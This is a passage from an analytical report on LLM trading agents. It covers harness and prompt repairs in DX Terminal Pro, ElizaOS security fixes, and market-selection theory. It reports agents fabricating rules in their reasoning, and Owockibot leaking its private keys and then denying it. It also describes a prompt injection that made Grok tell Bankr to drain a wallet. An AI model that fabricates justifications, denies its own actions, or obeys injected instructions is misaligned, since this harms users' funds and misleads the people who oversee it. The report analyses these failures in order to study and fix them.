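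The team replaced the percentages with comparative descriptions of the settings, which made agents trade more often at higher settings again. The pattern held in the live event, where agents at the lowest setting traded in 2.8% of cycles and those at the highest in 16.8%.

Some agents also misread the phrase "allocate up to 33%", which permits any amount up to a third. They treated a third as the correct weight for each token and traded back toward it every cycle as prices moved. At a 2.3% fee, an agent that sells 1% of its portfolio every five minutes to trim a position pays 0.023% of the portfolio each time, or about 6% over a day.

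The trade checks could not have prevented this, because trims that small are well within the size limit. The problem was how the model interpreted a number whose meaning was left open.

### The DOGPANTS crash

The event periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value, which the operator called a reap. According to DXRG's launch announcement, reaps would run from day 7 to day 19, and the eliminated token's liquidity would go toward buying the top performer. Holders of the eliminated token received compensation in proportion to their holdings, so a token close to elimination could be worth keeping even when its price chart looked disastrous.

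In a pre-launch test, a token called DOGPANTS crashed during a reap, and the agents issued 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The prompt had emphasized the crash over the compensation, and the model treated the crash as a sign that the reason for owning the token had failed. The team rewrote the passage to put the compensation first, in wording close to the event's whitepaper. In the affected test population, the share of capital that agents had put into tokens later rose from 42.9% to 78.0%, which Barton and colleagues call the largest single movement of the pre-launch period.

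They stress that the new text explained the rule and left the decision to the agent. The text wasn't entirely neutral, since the version used on the final day points out that selling before a reap can forfeit compensation and add fees. Holding more capital in tokens also helps only if the tokens keep their value. Still, this repair is easier to defend as an improvement than the one to the fee sentence, because any trader would need to know about the payout to value the token.

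### Invented rules, and the memory that kept them alive

In the tests, the model cited made-up rules in 57% of its sell decisions, such as "Hierarchy rule #2" and "Rule A", which were not in its instructions. It seems to have imitated the prompt's law-like wording.

An invented rule could then persist through the agent's memory. For example, if an agent cites "Rule A" to explain a sale, the harness records the decision and lists it among the agent's previous decisions in the next prompt. The model may then treat Rule A as an established rule and sell again because of it, which adds a second record. This cycle can continue without any market evidence for the rule, and each sale incurs another fee.

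Trading by elapsed time worked in much the same way. The agents' reasoning included remarks like "last trade was 6 ticks ago", where a tick is one cycle of about five minutes. Server scheduling sets the length of a cycle, which has no bearing on a token's prospects. But past decisions listed at regular intervals look like a pattern, and the model continued it. The team used the prompt to prohibit trading at fixed intervals and filtered repeated observations out of the memory. Barton and colleagues report that the habit became rarer in their samples but give no figure.

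To stop the model from inventing rules, the team removed the law-like wording and prohibited made-up thresholds and named rules. The final prompt also banned by name motives that the model had previously fabricated, such as "buffer rebuild" and "idle ETH urgency". Its line on memory read, "PREVIOUS DECISIONS show what you DID, not what you SHOULD do." The share of sell decisions that cited a false rule fell to 3%.

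The team also decided against a memory system that stores written lessons and retrieves the most similar ones. Much of what a lesson could add was already in the prompt, including the agent's holdings, its recent transactions and any waiting period before it could trade a token again. Older text could refer to market conditions that had since changed or to a strategy that was no longer active, and adding it often increased the risk of fabrication. The team instead gave the agents a short list of recent actions, each with its time, command and details, under a heading that identified them as past decisions. The owner's current strategies were in a separate section, which the prompt made the only binding source of strategy.

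This was a design judgement, and Barton and colleagues publish no measurements comparing the two kinds of memory. Their later fleet, DXAP, gives the judgement some support. They describe one DXAP agent that ran 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy and still cited it three weeks after the deletion. Two thirds of the fleet's 77,269 memory operations were attempts to condense notes, and 40% of those attempts made the notes longer. Agents that wrote to memory more often also earned less, though losing agents may have had more to write about.

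In live trading, the share of trades involving fabrication fell from 13.3% at the start of the event to 6.1% three weeks later. The share of observations involving fabrication stayed between 41% and 54% throughout. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 3% from the tests, which covered only sell decisions, but fabrication clearly persisted after the repair. Nobody patched the agents during the event, so a patch can't explain the decline in trades involving fabrication. Owners revised their strategies over those weeks, and the market and the agents' holdings also changed, but no test separates these possible explanations.

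### Changing the model instead

Each of these repairs changed the harness and kept the model, so they don't show how much a better model would have achieved. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) object in *When Agents Trade* that most studies of trading agents test models instead of agents, so those studies don't answer the question either. DXRG ran one internal comparison, in which the task was to construct a correct swap on Ethereum, taking account of the portfolio, the price and the market. Barton and colleagues report that Claude 4 succeeded 87% of the time in May 2025 and Claude 4.6 96% in March 2026. With harness changes like those in DX Terminal Pro, the success rate rose to 99.9%.

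Failures per thousand attempts fell from 130 to 40 with the newer model, then to 1 with the improved harness. This evidence is not enough to rank the two changes, because the comparison has no result for the older model with the improved harness. If that pairing had also come close to 99.9% success, the model upgrade would have made little difference.

The task also suits a harness particularly well because trade checks can reject a badly constructed swap, though they can't detect a bad decision to buy a token.

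On that harder question, changing the model seems to make very little difference. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from DXAP with three leading models and scored the choices by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result. All three scored between 2.63% and 2.64%, a difference well within the noise, though Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as Qwen3.7-plus. Such replays can't show what the models would have earned in live trading.

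Some harness changes appear to save money. The best evidence is DXAP's bracket, a pair of standing orders that automatically closes a position once it is down 2% or up 4%. In a paired comparison, adding the bracket improved results by 0.39% per position. Roughly 60% of the gain came from positions that would otherwise have ended in liquidation, where the exchange closes a leveraged position because its collateral is running out. Even so, the best of the 16 exit policies the team examined lost about 0.1% per position, which is statistically indistinguishable from breaking even.

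An instruction aimed at the same danger failed. The team told the model to calculate, before opening a position, how far the price could move before liquidation. The model did so in 45% of entries but chose the same position sizes. Positions with the calculation ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for those without it, probably because the model tended to write it out when it was already trading aggressively. In DXAP, the owner's risk slider largely fixed how much leverage an agent used, so the calculation could do little to change it. Rewording a prompt worked in DX Terminal Pro because the faults there came from how the model interpreted the text.

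Barton and colleagues go further and argue that the reliability of such agents depends on the whole system around the model. Evidence from other fields gives less support to this as a general claim. *MedicalHarness* (2026) tested every pairing of its models and harnesses three times on each of 107 medical tasks. The choice of model explained 58% of the variance in outcomes, the choice of harness 12%, and particular combinations of the two another 12%. The remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs.

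*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared harnesses on three benchmarks and found that the best one for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed with the benchmark. It concludes that a harness's value depends on both the model and the task. Barton and colleagues expect many of their fixes to carry over to other models, because the faults lay in things like sentence order and memory labelling. That is plausible, but a developer who upgrades the model would be wise to rerun the replays.

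### Owners and agents during the frozen run

From 26 February to 18 March 2026, DXRG left the prompt template and the rest of the harness unchanged. In a press release on the second day, DXRG (2026) described the owners' strategy as the only edge available, since every agent used the same model and infrastructure. Owners couldn't place trades, but they could rewrite their instructions and move the sliders at any time. Any change to an agent's configuration in response to a loss during those three weeks therefore came from its owner.

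Users could control the size of their agents' trades with a slider. Agents at the lowest setting spent about 2% of their available ETH on a purchase, and those at the highest spent about 95%. The sliders for holding style and diversification had weaker effects because safety rules in the prompt also influenced those decisions.

Owners who gave concrete instructions did better. Barton and colleagues found that owners who specified exit conditions or changes to particular settings closed in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or to pick winners. The later paper gives the same multiple but compares these owners with the median. Of the 87 owners who used only the sliders and the strategy form, not the chat, 41% closed in profit, compared with 16.2% of all vaults.

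Owners were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the results don't establish that clear instructions make agents profitable. Someone who writes down an exit condition may also know more about trading, or may have chosen better tokens. The group of 87 owners had about 36 profitable vaults, and it stands out partly because it had the highest rate of any active group the team looked at. Vaults with mainly Chinese-language strategies also did better than those with mainly English ones, but Barton and colleagues identify two confounders in that comparison, how active the groups were and how specific their strategies were. The owners who avoided chat could easily have differed from other owners in the same ways.

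With the harness frozen, DXRG also couldn't intervene when many agents bought or sold the same token at once. The rush into FEET on the third day happened without any communication between vaults. Each purchase raised the volume and momentum that other agents saw in their next prompts, and more of them bought. Selling could be just as concentrated. In the largest cascade, agents sold a token called POOPCOIN 438 times, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. Over the whole event, the team counted 3,878 times when at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes.

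The shared model, template and market data probably all contributed, but the study doesn't separate their effects. The agents still differed in their settings, holdings and instructions, so for 92.9% of trades, some agents were buying and others selling the same token within the same five minutes. An edit to the template would have reached every agent at once, so a mistaken patch, such as moving the fee sentence to the top, could have as large an effect as a good one.

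DXRG ran the event, built the harness and wrote both papers. Outsiders can check the trades on the public ledger, but the figures for the repairs and the swap test come from internal records. The laboratory has a commercial interest in finding that harnesses matter, because it builds them. But it also reports that its later fleet lost money, and it has retracted three of its earlier results.

Repairs don't always carry over from one system to the next, even within one laboratory. DXAP inherited the five sliders and the line of prompt templates from DX Terminal Pro. In the earlier system, the activity slider limited trading even when an owner's text called for more. Barton and colleagues found that agents at the lowest setting traded in 3.95% of cycles when given insistent instructions to trade, instead of 1.51%, still far below the rate at the highest setting. In DXAP, the text routinely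 overrode the slider, and agents traded much more often than their sliders specified.

After DXAP's losses, Barton and colleagues drew up further repairs. Code would reduce leverage when prices became more volatile, and a single order would open a position together with its protective bracket. As of September 2026, these were still plans. The second repair addresses a fault that no prompt could have fixed. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 newly opened positions had no protective orders because the software had hit a quota.

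## How fixes reach agents built on ElizaOS and similar software

DXRG ran all the agents in DX Terminal Pro itself, so an edit to the prompt template could have changed every agent by the next cycle. Nobody has that control over agents built on ElizaOS, open-source software that developers download, adapt and run on their own servers. Its maintainers can publish a fix, but each agent's operator has to install it.

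### How an ElizaOS agent is put together

ElizaOS surrounds the model with three kinds of component. Providers collect information for the prompt, such as the wallet's balance or a token's price. Actions are the things the model can choose to do, each with its own code to carry it out. Evaluators run after the model responds and can extract facts from the exchange and store them for later prompts. When an agent sells a token, for example, a Provider may have supplied the price, an Action builds and sends the transaction, and an Evaluator may store a note about the sale that appears in a prompt the following week.

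Agents trade through plugins, optional packages that can contain their own Providers, Actions and Evaluators. According to *github elizaOS/eliza v0.1.8*, NewReleases' copy of the release notes, that early version added a plugin for Hyperliquid, an exchange for perpetual futures. Outside developers also publish plugins, such as one elizaOS (2025) listed in December 2025 that gives agents functions for decentralised finance.

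Each operator then supplies the wallet keys and the agent's instructions in private configuration files. The elizaOS setup guide *secrets management* shows this with an agent called TradingBot.

A fault in the core software affects every agent running that version, and one repair can fix them all. A repair to a trading plugin reaches only the agents that use the plugin. If an operator has told an agent to buy whenever a price falls by 10%, that instruction is in the operator's own files, so an ElizaOS release won't change it.

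### The flaw of December 2025

In December 2025, a contributor called Jin audited ElizaOS using Anthropic's Claude and found that outsiders could read agents' secrets, including private keys, from unprotected servers. A machine-written summary of the developers' discussion on 10 December (elizaOS, 2025) gives two causes. The software was copying the operator's environment settings, which often include private keys, into an unencrypted part of the agent's configuration. The setup tool also didn't prompt operators to set the access token that would have blocked outsiders.

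A developer called Stan traced the copying fault to a change he had made, which first appeared in version 1.6.4. He had corrected it in commit a1941c6, about two and a half weeks after introducing it. Meanwhile, one live deployment had been exposing its private keys on the public internet and needed a separate emergency fix.

The project's pages are inconsistent about the last affected version. One gives the range as 1.6.4 "through" 1.6.5-alpha.8, an early test release of version 1.6.5. According to the summary of the discussion, Stan said the flaw affected versions "until" alpha.8, and both a weekly developer update from elizaOS (2025) and a notice to users from elizaOS (2025) place the fix in alpha.8. The last affected version was most likely alpha.7, and "through" is probably a misreading of "until".

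NewReleases' *github elizaOS/eliza v1.6.5* lists 24 changes, and none of their titles mentions exposed secrets. An operator who relied on these release notes would have had no reason to install the release urgently.

In a related fault, the server encrypted an agent's secrets before adding the environment settings, so the added settings stayed unencrypted. *fix* (standujar, 2025) reversed the order and added tests. Two AI reviewers, GitHub Copilot and Claude, examined the code, and the project merged it on 10 December. GitHub's record of the merge shows that 8 of 17 automated checks passed. The rest may have failed, not finished or not needed to run.

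That repair isn't in the notes for 1.6.5 either, and it seems to have missed the release. The security company Aikido's advisory *@elizaos/server is vulnerable to Protection Mechanism Failure* (2025) says the encryption fault affected server versions 1.0.0 to 1.6.5 and that 1.7.0 fixed it. Another Aikido advisory, *@elizaos/cli is vulnerable to Insufficiently Protected Credentials*, covers the command-line tool that operators use to set up and start agents. Up to version 1.7.1, this tool could copy unrelated settings from the operator's computer into an agent's secrets. Version 1.7.2 filters them out. Aikido rates the encryption fault as medium risk and the command-line fault as low.

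The table combines these ranges for an operator who keeps the server and the command-line tool on the same version.

| Installed version | Secrets readable by outsiders | Settings added after encryption | Unrelated settings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 up to the release before 1.6.4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.6.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.6.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.7.0 and 1.7.1 | No | No | Yes |
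| 1.7.2 | No | No | No |

Operators who had put off updating to 1.6.4 avoided the worst of the three flaws. The developer update that announced the security fix also suggested going back to 1.6.4 as a temporary workaround for database errors, but that was the first version with the security flaw. An operator could easily have followed that advice without noticing the conflict, because the database errors stopped agents from working, while agents with exposed keys kept working.

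Anyone who copied a private key while it was exposed can still empty the wallet after the update. The operator also has to move the funds to a wallet with a new key, which a release can't do for them.

Claude's part in the audit is encouraging evidence for AI-assisted security work, but it is a single success, with no count of false alarms or missed flaws. According to a strategy report from elizaOS (2025), dated 11 December, secrets were still exposed in the project's code at the time. The command-line fault also remained in version 1.7.1. The project kept using AI-assisted review, and NewReleases' *github elizaOS/eliza v1.7.1* lists a change that added security and maintenance jobs to the project's automated Claude reviews.

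### From release to installation

Once a fix is public, its effect depends on how quickly operators install it. A simple model assumes that the operators who haven't yet updated do so at a constant rate $\lambda$. The share still unpatched after $t$ weeks is then

$$u(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If agents were patched at a rate of 0.2 a week (an invented figure), $u(4) = e^{-0.8} \approx 0.45$, so about 45% of them would remain unpatched after four weeks. That share would fall to 10% after eleven and a half weeks.

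The same arithmetic applies to releases that introduce a flaw, so faster updating shortens exposure to old flaws but also spreads new ones sooner. If operators install a faulty version at the same rate and the fix comes out two and a half weeks after it, about 39% of them ($1 - e^{-0.5}$) will have the faulty version by then.

Some operators never install the fix. If 30% of agents run on forks, which are separate copies of the code that their owners maintain themselves, and none of these owners adopts the fix, the unpatched share after four weeks is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.45$, or about 61%, and it never falls below 30%. A fork's owner can copy a repair across by hand, but this gets harder as the two versions diverge. One fork on GitHub still carries an early elizaOS README that lists trading as a use case, but this doesn't prove that anyone is running the old code.

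The rate of 0.2 is not an estimate for ElizaOS. The public evidence is anecdotal, but it shows that different versions are in use at the same time. In July 2025, elizaOS (2025) advised users of older versions to move to 1.2.12 because of a bug that affected custom plugin Actions. In September, elizaOS (2025) reported that conflicts between versions 1.4.3 and 1.5.10 of the command-line tool were making installation harder for new developers.

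According to NewReleases' *github elizaOS/eliza v1.5.9*, the command-line tool had begun to follow an operator's distribution channel when it checked for updates. This helps keep people running real money on stable software from getting experimental code by accident. But the December fix came out first in an alpha release, so the tool presumably didn't offer it to operators on the stable channel, who would have had to learn of it some other way.

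Even the maintainers, who publish the fixes, fell behind on updates. In the same week as the audit, they found that attackers had put a cryptocurrency miner on the project's website, probably by exploiting an outdated dependency. A hobbyist running a trading agent on a rented server will probably miss fixes too.

### What the fixes are for

The security flaws show how a fix reaches agents, but the argument from competition depends on fixes that change how agents trade. The release notes for versions 1.6.5 and 1.7.1 list 44 changes. Judging by their titles, none is about trading decisions. Reliability accounts for 24, including bug fixes, tests, builds, databases and speed. Another four concern security, and the remaining 16 are new features, display changes, documentation and housekeeping. Three of the security changes deal with controls on who can read which database rows, and the fourth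 is the change to the Claude reviews.

Some of the reliability entries could arguably go in other categories, but few could plausibly go under trading. The sample is small, however, with only two releases, and it covers only the framework's main code. Developers of separate trading plugins may have corrected their trading logic many times without those fixes appearing in these releases. The sample does suggest that operators shouldn't expect an agent to trade better just because they install every core release.

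A change with no obvious connection to trading can still affect it. elizaOS's *Releases* shows that version 1.3.0 converted some shared prompts from JSON to XML, two formats for structured text. In DX Terminal Pro, moving one sentence in a prompt changed how often the agents cited fees, so reformatting a whole prompt could plausibly change which tokens an agent buys. Operators could not predict the direction of that change from the release notes.

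Encrypting keys doesn't protect agents against planted memories, because encryption doesn't check whether a stored record is true. None of the 44 titles mentions this problem, but another release or a plugin might address it.

Documented changes made after ordinary trading losses are harder to find than those made after thefts, probably because a theft is much easier to recognise as a fault. The closest example is the set of repairs DXRG planned after DXAP's losses.

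### How Bankr and Owockibot responded

Bankr lets people trade by sending plain-language instructions to an AI, including through posts on the social network X. It creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with its bot. In 2026 an attacker used prompt injection to make Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, tell Bankr to transfer tokens out of the wallet linked to Grok's account. BeInCrypto's headline, *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, gives one figure for the loss, while TodayOnChain values the three billion tokens at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer.

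An earlier version of Bankr's agent blocked replies from Grok to stop one model from passing injected instructions to another. The developers left the block out when they rewrote the agent, then restored it in a stricter form after the theft. A rewrite can therefore remove a fix without anyone deciding that the problem no longer matters. The test suite in the ElizaOS encryption fix guards against this, as long as developers keep running the tests.

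Since Bankr operates the service, restoring the block protected all its users at once. The company also introduced access keys with limited permissions and a list of approved internet addresses, but TodayOnChain describes the list as optional. Users have to turn on an optional feature, so even a centrally run service can have an adoption curve like the one for ElizaOS.

On 19 May 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the company halted swaps, transfers and token launches while it investigated, and promised to reimburse all lost funds. The size of the loss is unclear. Bitcoinist says some users reported losing up to $150,000 from a single wallet, but gives no confirmed total. *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* puts the loss across all 14 wallets at about $150,000.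 Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, identified three addresses linked to the attacker that held $440,000 in total, though some of that money may not have come from Bankr's users.

The cause is disputed too. Yu Xian thought the attacker had again exploited the connection between Grok and Bankr's bot, partly through prompt injection. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur who lost Ether from a wallet tied to an AI assistant, said there was no sign of anyone else logging into his Bankr account, which pointed to stolen private keys. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets and check their computers for malware. This advice makes most sense if keys had leaked, but it is also a reasonable precaution while the cause is unknown. The two explanations call for different fixes, because a stricter block on messages from Grok would not stop someone who has a stolen key.

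The response to Owockibot's leak in February 2026 was much simpler. The autonomous agent had published its wallet's private keys in several places and denied doing so. MEXC's *Can AI agents protect private keys?* (2026) reports that the bot was disconnected and stopped its crypto activity. Losses came to only about $2,100 because the agent had never held much money, a limit that worked without anyone having to foresee how the keys would leak.

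Both operators stopped the immediate danger, but neither made an agent better at choosing trades. Bankr wanted to reopen, so it had to find and repair the cause. Owockibot's team prevented further losses by taking it offline, so they didn't need to understand why the model had revealed the keys.

### Who bears a reimbursed loss

Reimbursement changes which adaptation channel a loss acts on. Suppose a user has $10,000 in a wallet that an agent controls, and a thief takes $4,000 because of a flaw in the agent's software. Without compensation, the agent now trades with $6,000, and a competitor with sounder software has gained ground on it. If the operator repays a fraction $r$ of the loss $L$, the user's capital falls by only

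$$(1 - r)L.$$

At $r = 1$ the wallet is back to $10,000, so its balance no longer distinguishes the flawed agent from a sound one. The user may still distrust the agent and leave, but the loss no longer reduces the agent's capital.

Reimbursement shifts the loss to whoever pays for it. An operator that pays from its own revenue has a strong reason to fix the flaw before it has to pay again, so reimbursement can increase the pressure to patch while reducing the effect on capital. That incentive is weaker when someone else pays, such as an insurer or the holders of a project's token. In its statement of 19 May, Bankr only promised reimbursement, which does not affect a wallet's balance until it is paid.

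Reported theft totals can greatly overstate how much an agent or its users permanently lost. The blockchain analytics company Nominis (2026) counted about $62.2 million in gross losses across eleven major crypto incidents in June 2026, though these did not necessarily involve AI agents. Projects later reimbursed, recovered or destroyed a significant part of that amount.

Bankr's promise covered funds taken from compromised wallets. Users normally have no such claim when their agent buys a token that then falls by half, so ordinary trading losses still reduce the capital the agent trades with.

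## How losses and withdrawals shift capital between agents

When an agent loses money and nobody reimburses it, it has less to trade with, even if its memory is empty and its developers do nothing. Let $W_t$ be the capital the agent controls at time $t$, $r_{t+1}$ its return after fees over the next period, and $F_{t+1}$ the deposits minus the withdrawals in that period. Then

$$W_{t+1} = W_t(1 + r_{t+1}) + F_{t+1}.$$

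The first term responds to a loss automatically. A vault that starts with 10 ETH and loses 30% has 7 ETH left, whatever its owner thinks of the agent. The second term depends on the owner's beliefs. One owner might decide the agent is bad at trading and withdraw 4 ETH, while another might expect a recovery and add 3 ETH, which brings the vault back to 10 ETH.

Losses and withdrawals change how much of the market's money follows an agent's decision rule, but not the rule itself. An agent with 3 ETH will keep making the mistakes it made with 10, apart from any effect of the smaller balance in its prompt. If agents with better rules gain capital at the expense of the others, trading improves across the market even though no individual agent has improved.

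### Selection without reasoning

The market selection hypothesis is the idea that markets move wealth toward good decision-makers. Alchian (1950) proposed an early version in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, arguing that firms' survival depends on their realised profits, whether those come from skill or luck. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving would be the ones on that road, even though none of them had chosen it wisely or changed course.

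Alchian cautioned that surviving firms can be far from optimal, because a firm has to beat only its actual competitors. Long survival isn't good evidence of skill either. He cites a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing.

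In 1953, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that businesses behaving like informed profit-maximisers will prosper and expand, while others will lose resources and survive only if outsiders add more. In the capital equation, this means a losing agent needs a positive $F$ to survive. Blume and Easley (2008) quote Friedman's passage in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* and point out that economists long accepted such arguments without a formal analysis.

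### A bet on a 60% event

A repeated bet is the simplest illustration of the formal version. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening each round, and every dollar staked on the correct outcome pays back two dollars. Two agents stake all their wealth every round. One puts 60% on the event and 40% against it, and the other splits its money evenly.

The second agent always gets back exactly what it staked. The first gains 20% when the event happens and loses 20% when it doesn't, so its logarithmic wealth grows on average by

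$$0.6 \ln 1.2 + 0.4 \ln 0.8 \approx 0.0201$$

per round. If the two start with equal wealth, the first will have 99 times as much as the second once its lead in log wealth reaches $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, which takes about 228 rounds on average. Luck still matters at that point, since there is roughly a 6% chance that the 50:50 agent is ahead after 228 rounds.

The agents could also bet against each other, with their own trades setting the odds. As *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) points out, prices cancel out of the ratio between two traders' wealth, so the figure of 228 rounds stays the same. The price of a claim that pays $1 if the event happens would start at 55 cents, halfway between the two agents' implied probabilities, and move toward 60 cents as the better agent gained wealth. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey shows that wealth shares in such a market change by the same formula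 that a Bayesian uses to update the probabilities of competing hypotheses, so the market price adjusts to past outcomes even though neither agent does.

Few trading agents have an edge this large. If the event had a 51% chance and the better agent split its money 51:49, its advantage would be only 0.0002 per round, and the ratio of the two agents' capital would take about 23,000 rounds to reach 99:1. Vaults in DX Terminal Pro averaged four on-chain actions a day, and at that rate 23,000 rounds would take nearly sixteen years. An edge one tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to shift the same amount of capital, for much the same reason that a small edge is hard to tell from luck.

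### What the theorems assume

Real traders also decide how much of their wealth to spend, and they may not be able to bet on everything they have an opinion about. The main theorems treat these choices differently. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) describes a 1992 result by Lawrence Blume and David Easley and extends it. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) generalises further. All three results mainly concern complete markets, in which traders can bet for or against every possible outcome.

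| Result | Saving | Beliefs | Who ends up with the wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blume and Easley, 1992 | Everyone saves the same share | At least one trader bets to maximise expected log wealth, using the true probabilities | Traders who bet this way |
| Sandroni, 2000 | Traders choose how much to save and are equally patient | Some traders predict correctly | Traders who predict correctly |
| Blume and Easley, 2006 | Traders choose how much to save and may differ in patience | Everyone may be wrong | Traders with the best combination of patience and accuracy |

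The third result also requires the economy's total resources to stay within fixed bounds. For repeated independent events, the 2008 survey expresses the combination of patience and accuracy as a survival index,

$$s_i = \ln \beta_i - I_i.$$

Here $\beta_i$ measures trader $i$'s patience and, in the simplest version, is also the fraction of wealth the trader reinvests each round. $I_i$ is the average log growth the trader gives up by betting on the wrong probabilities. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses its whole share.

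An agent that reinvests more of its wealth can therefore beat a more accurate one. The 50:50 agent has $I = 0.020$, so if it reinvests 98% of its wealth each round, its index is about −0.040. An agent that knows the true probability but reinvests only 95% has an index of −0.051 and eventually loses everything to the less accurate agent. A trading agent reinvests whatever its owner doesn't withdraw, so an owner who regularly takes profits out of an accurate agent can cause it to lose the market to a less accurate one.

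Letting traders choose how much to save can even reverse the result. Suppose two traders face the 60% bet, and both are more cautious than an agent that maximises expected log wealth (their relative risk aversion is 2 instead of 1). By the formula in the 2008 survey, the trader that knows the true probability splits its money about 55:45. The other believes the probability is 69%, so it splits 60:40, which is the split that makes wealth grow fastest. If both reinvest the same share, the mistaken trader gains about 0.005 in log wealth on the accurate one per round. If each chooses how much to save, the mistaken trader spends more now because it expects better returns. The accurate trader then keeps about 1.5% more of its wealth each round, which more than offsets its slower-growing split, so it wins.

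The backers of a language model with a wallet, not the model itself, decide how much it saves, and they may not share the forecasts behind its trades. The 1992 result is therefore the closest of the three to on-chain agents. It also gives the least reason to expect capital to move to the most accurate agents because, as Sandroni notes, the most accurate traders need not prosper most when nobody bets to maximise expected log wealth.

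Incomplete markets can also reduce an accurate trader's share of wealth. In one example from the survey, two traders buy an asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, while the other always expects the money to triple and therefore saves more. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to under 2% in ten periods, because it has no way to bet against the optimist. In DX Terminal Pro, a vault could likewise sell only tokens it already held, so an agent that expected FEET to fall could avoid holding it but couldn't profit from the fall.

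These theorems are also less relevant to coherence than the competition argument needs them to be. In the 2000 and 2006 results, every trader maximises expected utility, so even the traders who lose everything are coherent. Blume and Easley report one study, by Condie in 2008, that adds traders who dislike unknown odds and choose whatever looks best in the worst case, which can violate expected utility. These traders vanished in competition with expected-utility maximisers whose beliefs were correct when the economy as a whole carried risk. If it carried none, they could survive by holding a riskless portfolio, but they did not influence prices. This gives the competition argument some support, but only for one departure from expected utility, in complete markets, against rivals who already know the true probabilities.

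### A coherent agent that goes broke

An agent whose utility equals its wealth tries to make as much money as possible on average. In the 60% bet, a dollar staked on the event returns $1.20 on average and a dollar staked against it returns $0.80, so the agent stakes everything on the event every round.

After $n$ rounds, an agent that bets everything each round has an expected wealth of $1.2^n$ times its starting amount, but it has money left only if it has won every round, which has probability $0.6^n$. After ten rounds, its expected wealth is 6.2 times the starting amount, compared with about 1.5 times for the 60:40 agent. It has a 0.6% chance of still having money, in which case it has 1,024 times its starting amount. The probability that it goes broke approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

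This agent is coherent, so it can't be money-pumped, and it has the right probability. It still goes broke because it maximises expected wealth, while selection over many rounds favours agents whose wealth typically grows fastest. The Kelly rule, named after John Kelly, who described it in a 1956 paper, maximises expected log wealth, and here it gives the 60:40 split.

The 2006 theorem, which implies that attitudes to risk make no difference to survival, does not contradict this example because it excludes agents that stake everything. It assumes that each extra dollar matters less to a trader than the one before, and that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as the trader's wealth approaches zero. A trader with those preferences would never stake everything.

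An incoherent agent can do better than either of the coherent losers. Suppose an agent splits its bets 60:40 but has circular preferences among three tokens, so it keeps swapping them and loses 0.5% of its wealth to fees each round. Its log wealth still grows by about 0.015 per round, so it outgrows the coherent 50:50 agent and outlasts the one that bets everything.

The circular agent does fall behind a rival that also bets 60:40 but doesn't pay those fees. The two make identical bets, so luck affects them equally, and the rival reaches a 99:1 lead after about 920 rounds. Competition can therefore put an incoherent agent at a disadvantage quite reliably, provided that some competitor trades just as well in every other respect.

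Firms can fail for a similar reason. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a 1999 result by Dutta and Radner about firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends. The best policy for such a firm caps the earnings it retains, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. Firms that retain more cash can last indefinitely, though they are worth less to their owners. An agent whose owner withdraws every profit above a fixed balance is in the same position as the dividend-maximising firm.

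### The case for mistaken traders

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) argue in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* that traders with false beliefs, known as noise traders, could survive among well-informed ones because they make prices unpredictable, which discourages informed traders from betting heavily against them. Noise traders can also earn higher expected returns for bearing the extra risk they create.

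An agent can have higher expected returns and still not survive, as happened to the agent that bet everything. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) examines the survival of noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary and don't affect prices. The probability that these traders eventually hold a large share of all wealth can be close to one, even though they take too much risk and spend more than rational investors.

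In the 2008 survey, Blume and Easley object that fixed prices protect the noise traders. If traders with false beliefs held most of the wealth, their beliefs would move prices, and informed traders could profit from the errors. Blume and Easley also reject the idea that noise traders can thrive as a group while nearly every member fails. If 1,000 agents each stake everything on a separate 60% event every round, about six remain after ten rounds. On average, the group then has about four times as much money as 1,000 agents that split their bets 60:40. After twenty rounds, the chance that even one remains is under 4%, and only an infinitely large group could keep thriving forever through its few lucky members.

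The traders in De Long and colleagues' model take much milder risks than these, but Blume and Easley prove the same point for milder mistakes in their own model. I wouldn't trust either side's conclusion to hold in every on-chain market.

The assumption that noise traders don't move prices is reasonable for a small agent trading Bitcoin, but not for a token like FEET, where the vaults' own purchases drew in more buyers.

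A bad decision rule can stay in the market for years, even as each agent that uses it goes broke, because anyone can launch another agent on-chain from the same framework. The 1990 model fixes the number of noise traders by assumption, and Blume and Easley say it therefore can't address survival.

### How fund investors respond to returns

Withdrawals could speed up selection if backers recognise bad agents and leave them. Mutual funds offer decades of evidence on how investors behave. Berk and Tonks (2007), in *Return Persistence and Fund Flows in the Worst Performing Mutual Funds*, rearrange the capital equation to measure flows as a fund's assets at the end of the year minus what it would have held from returns alone.

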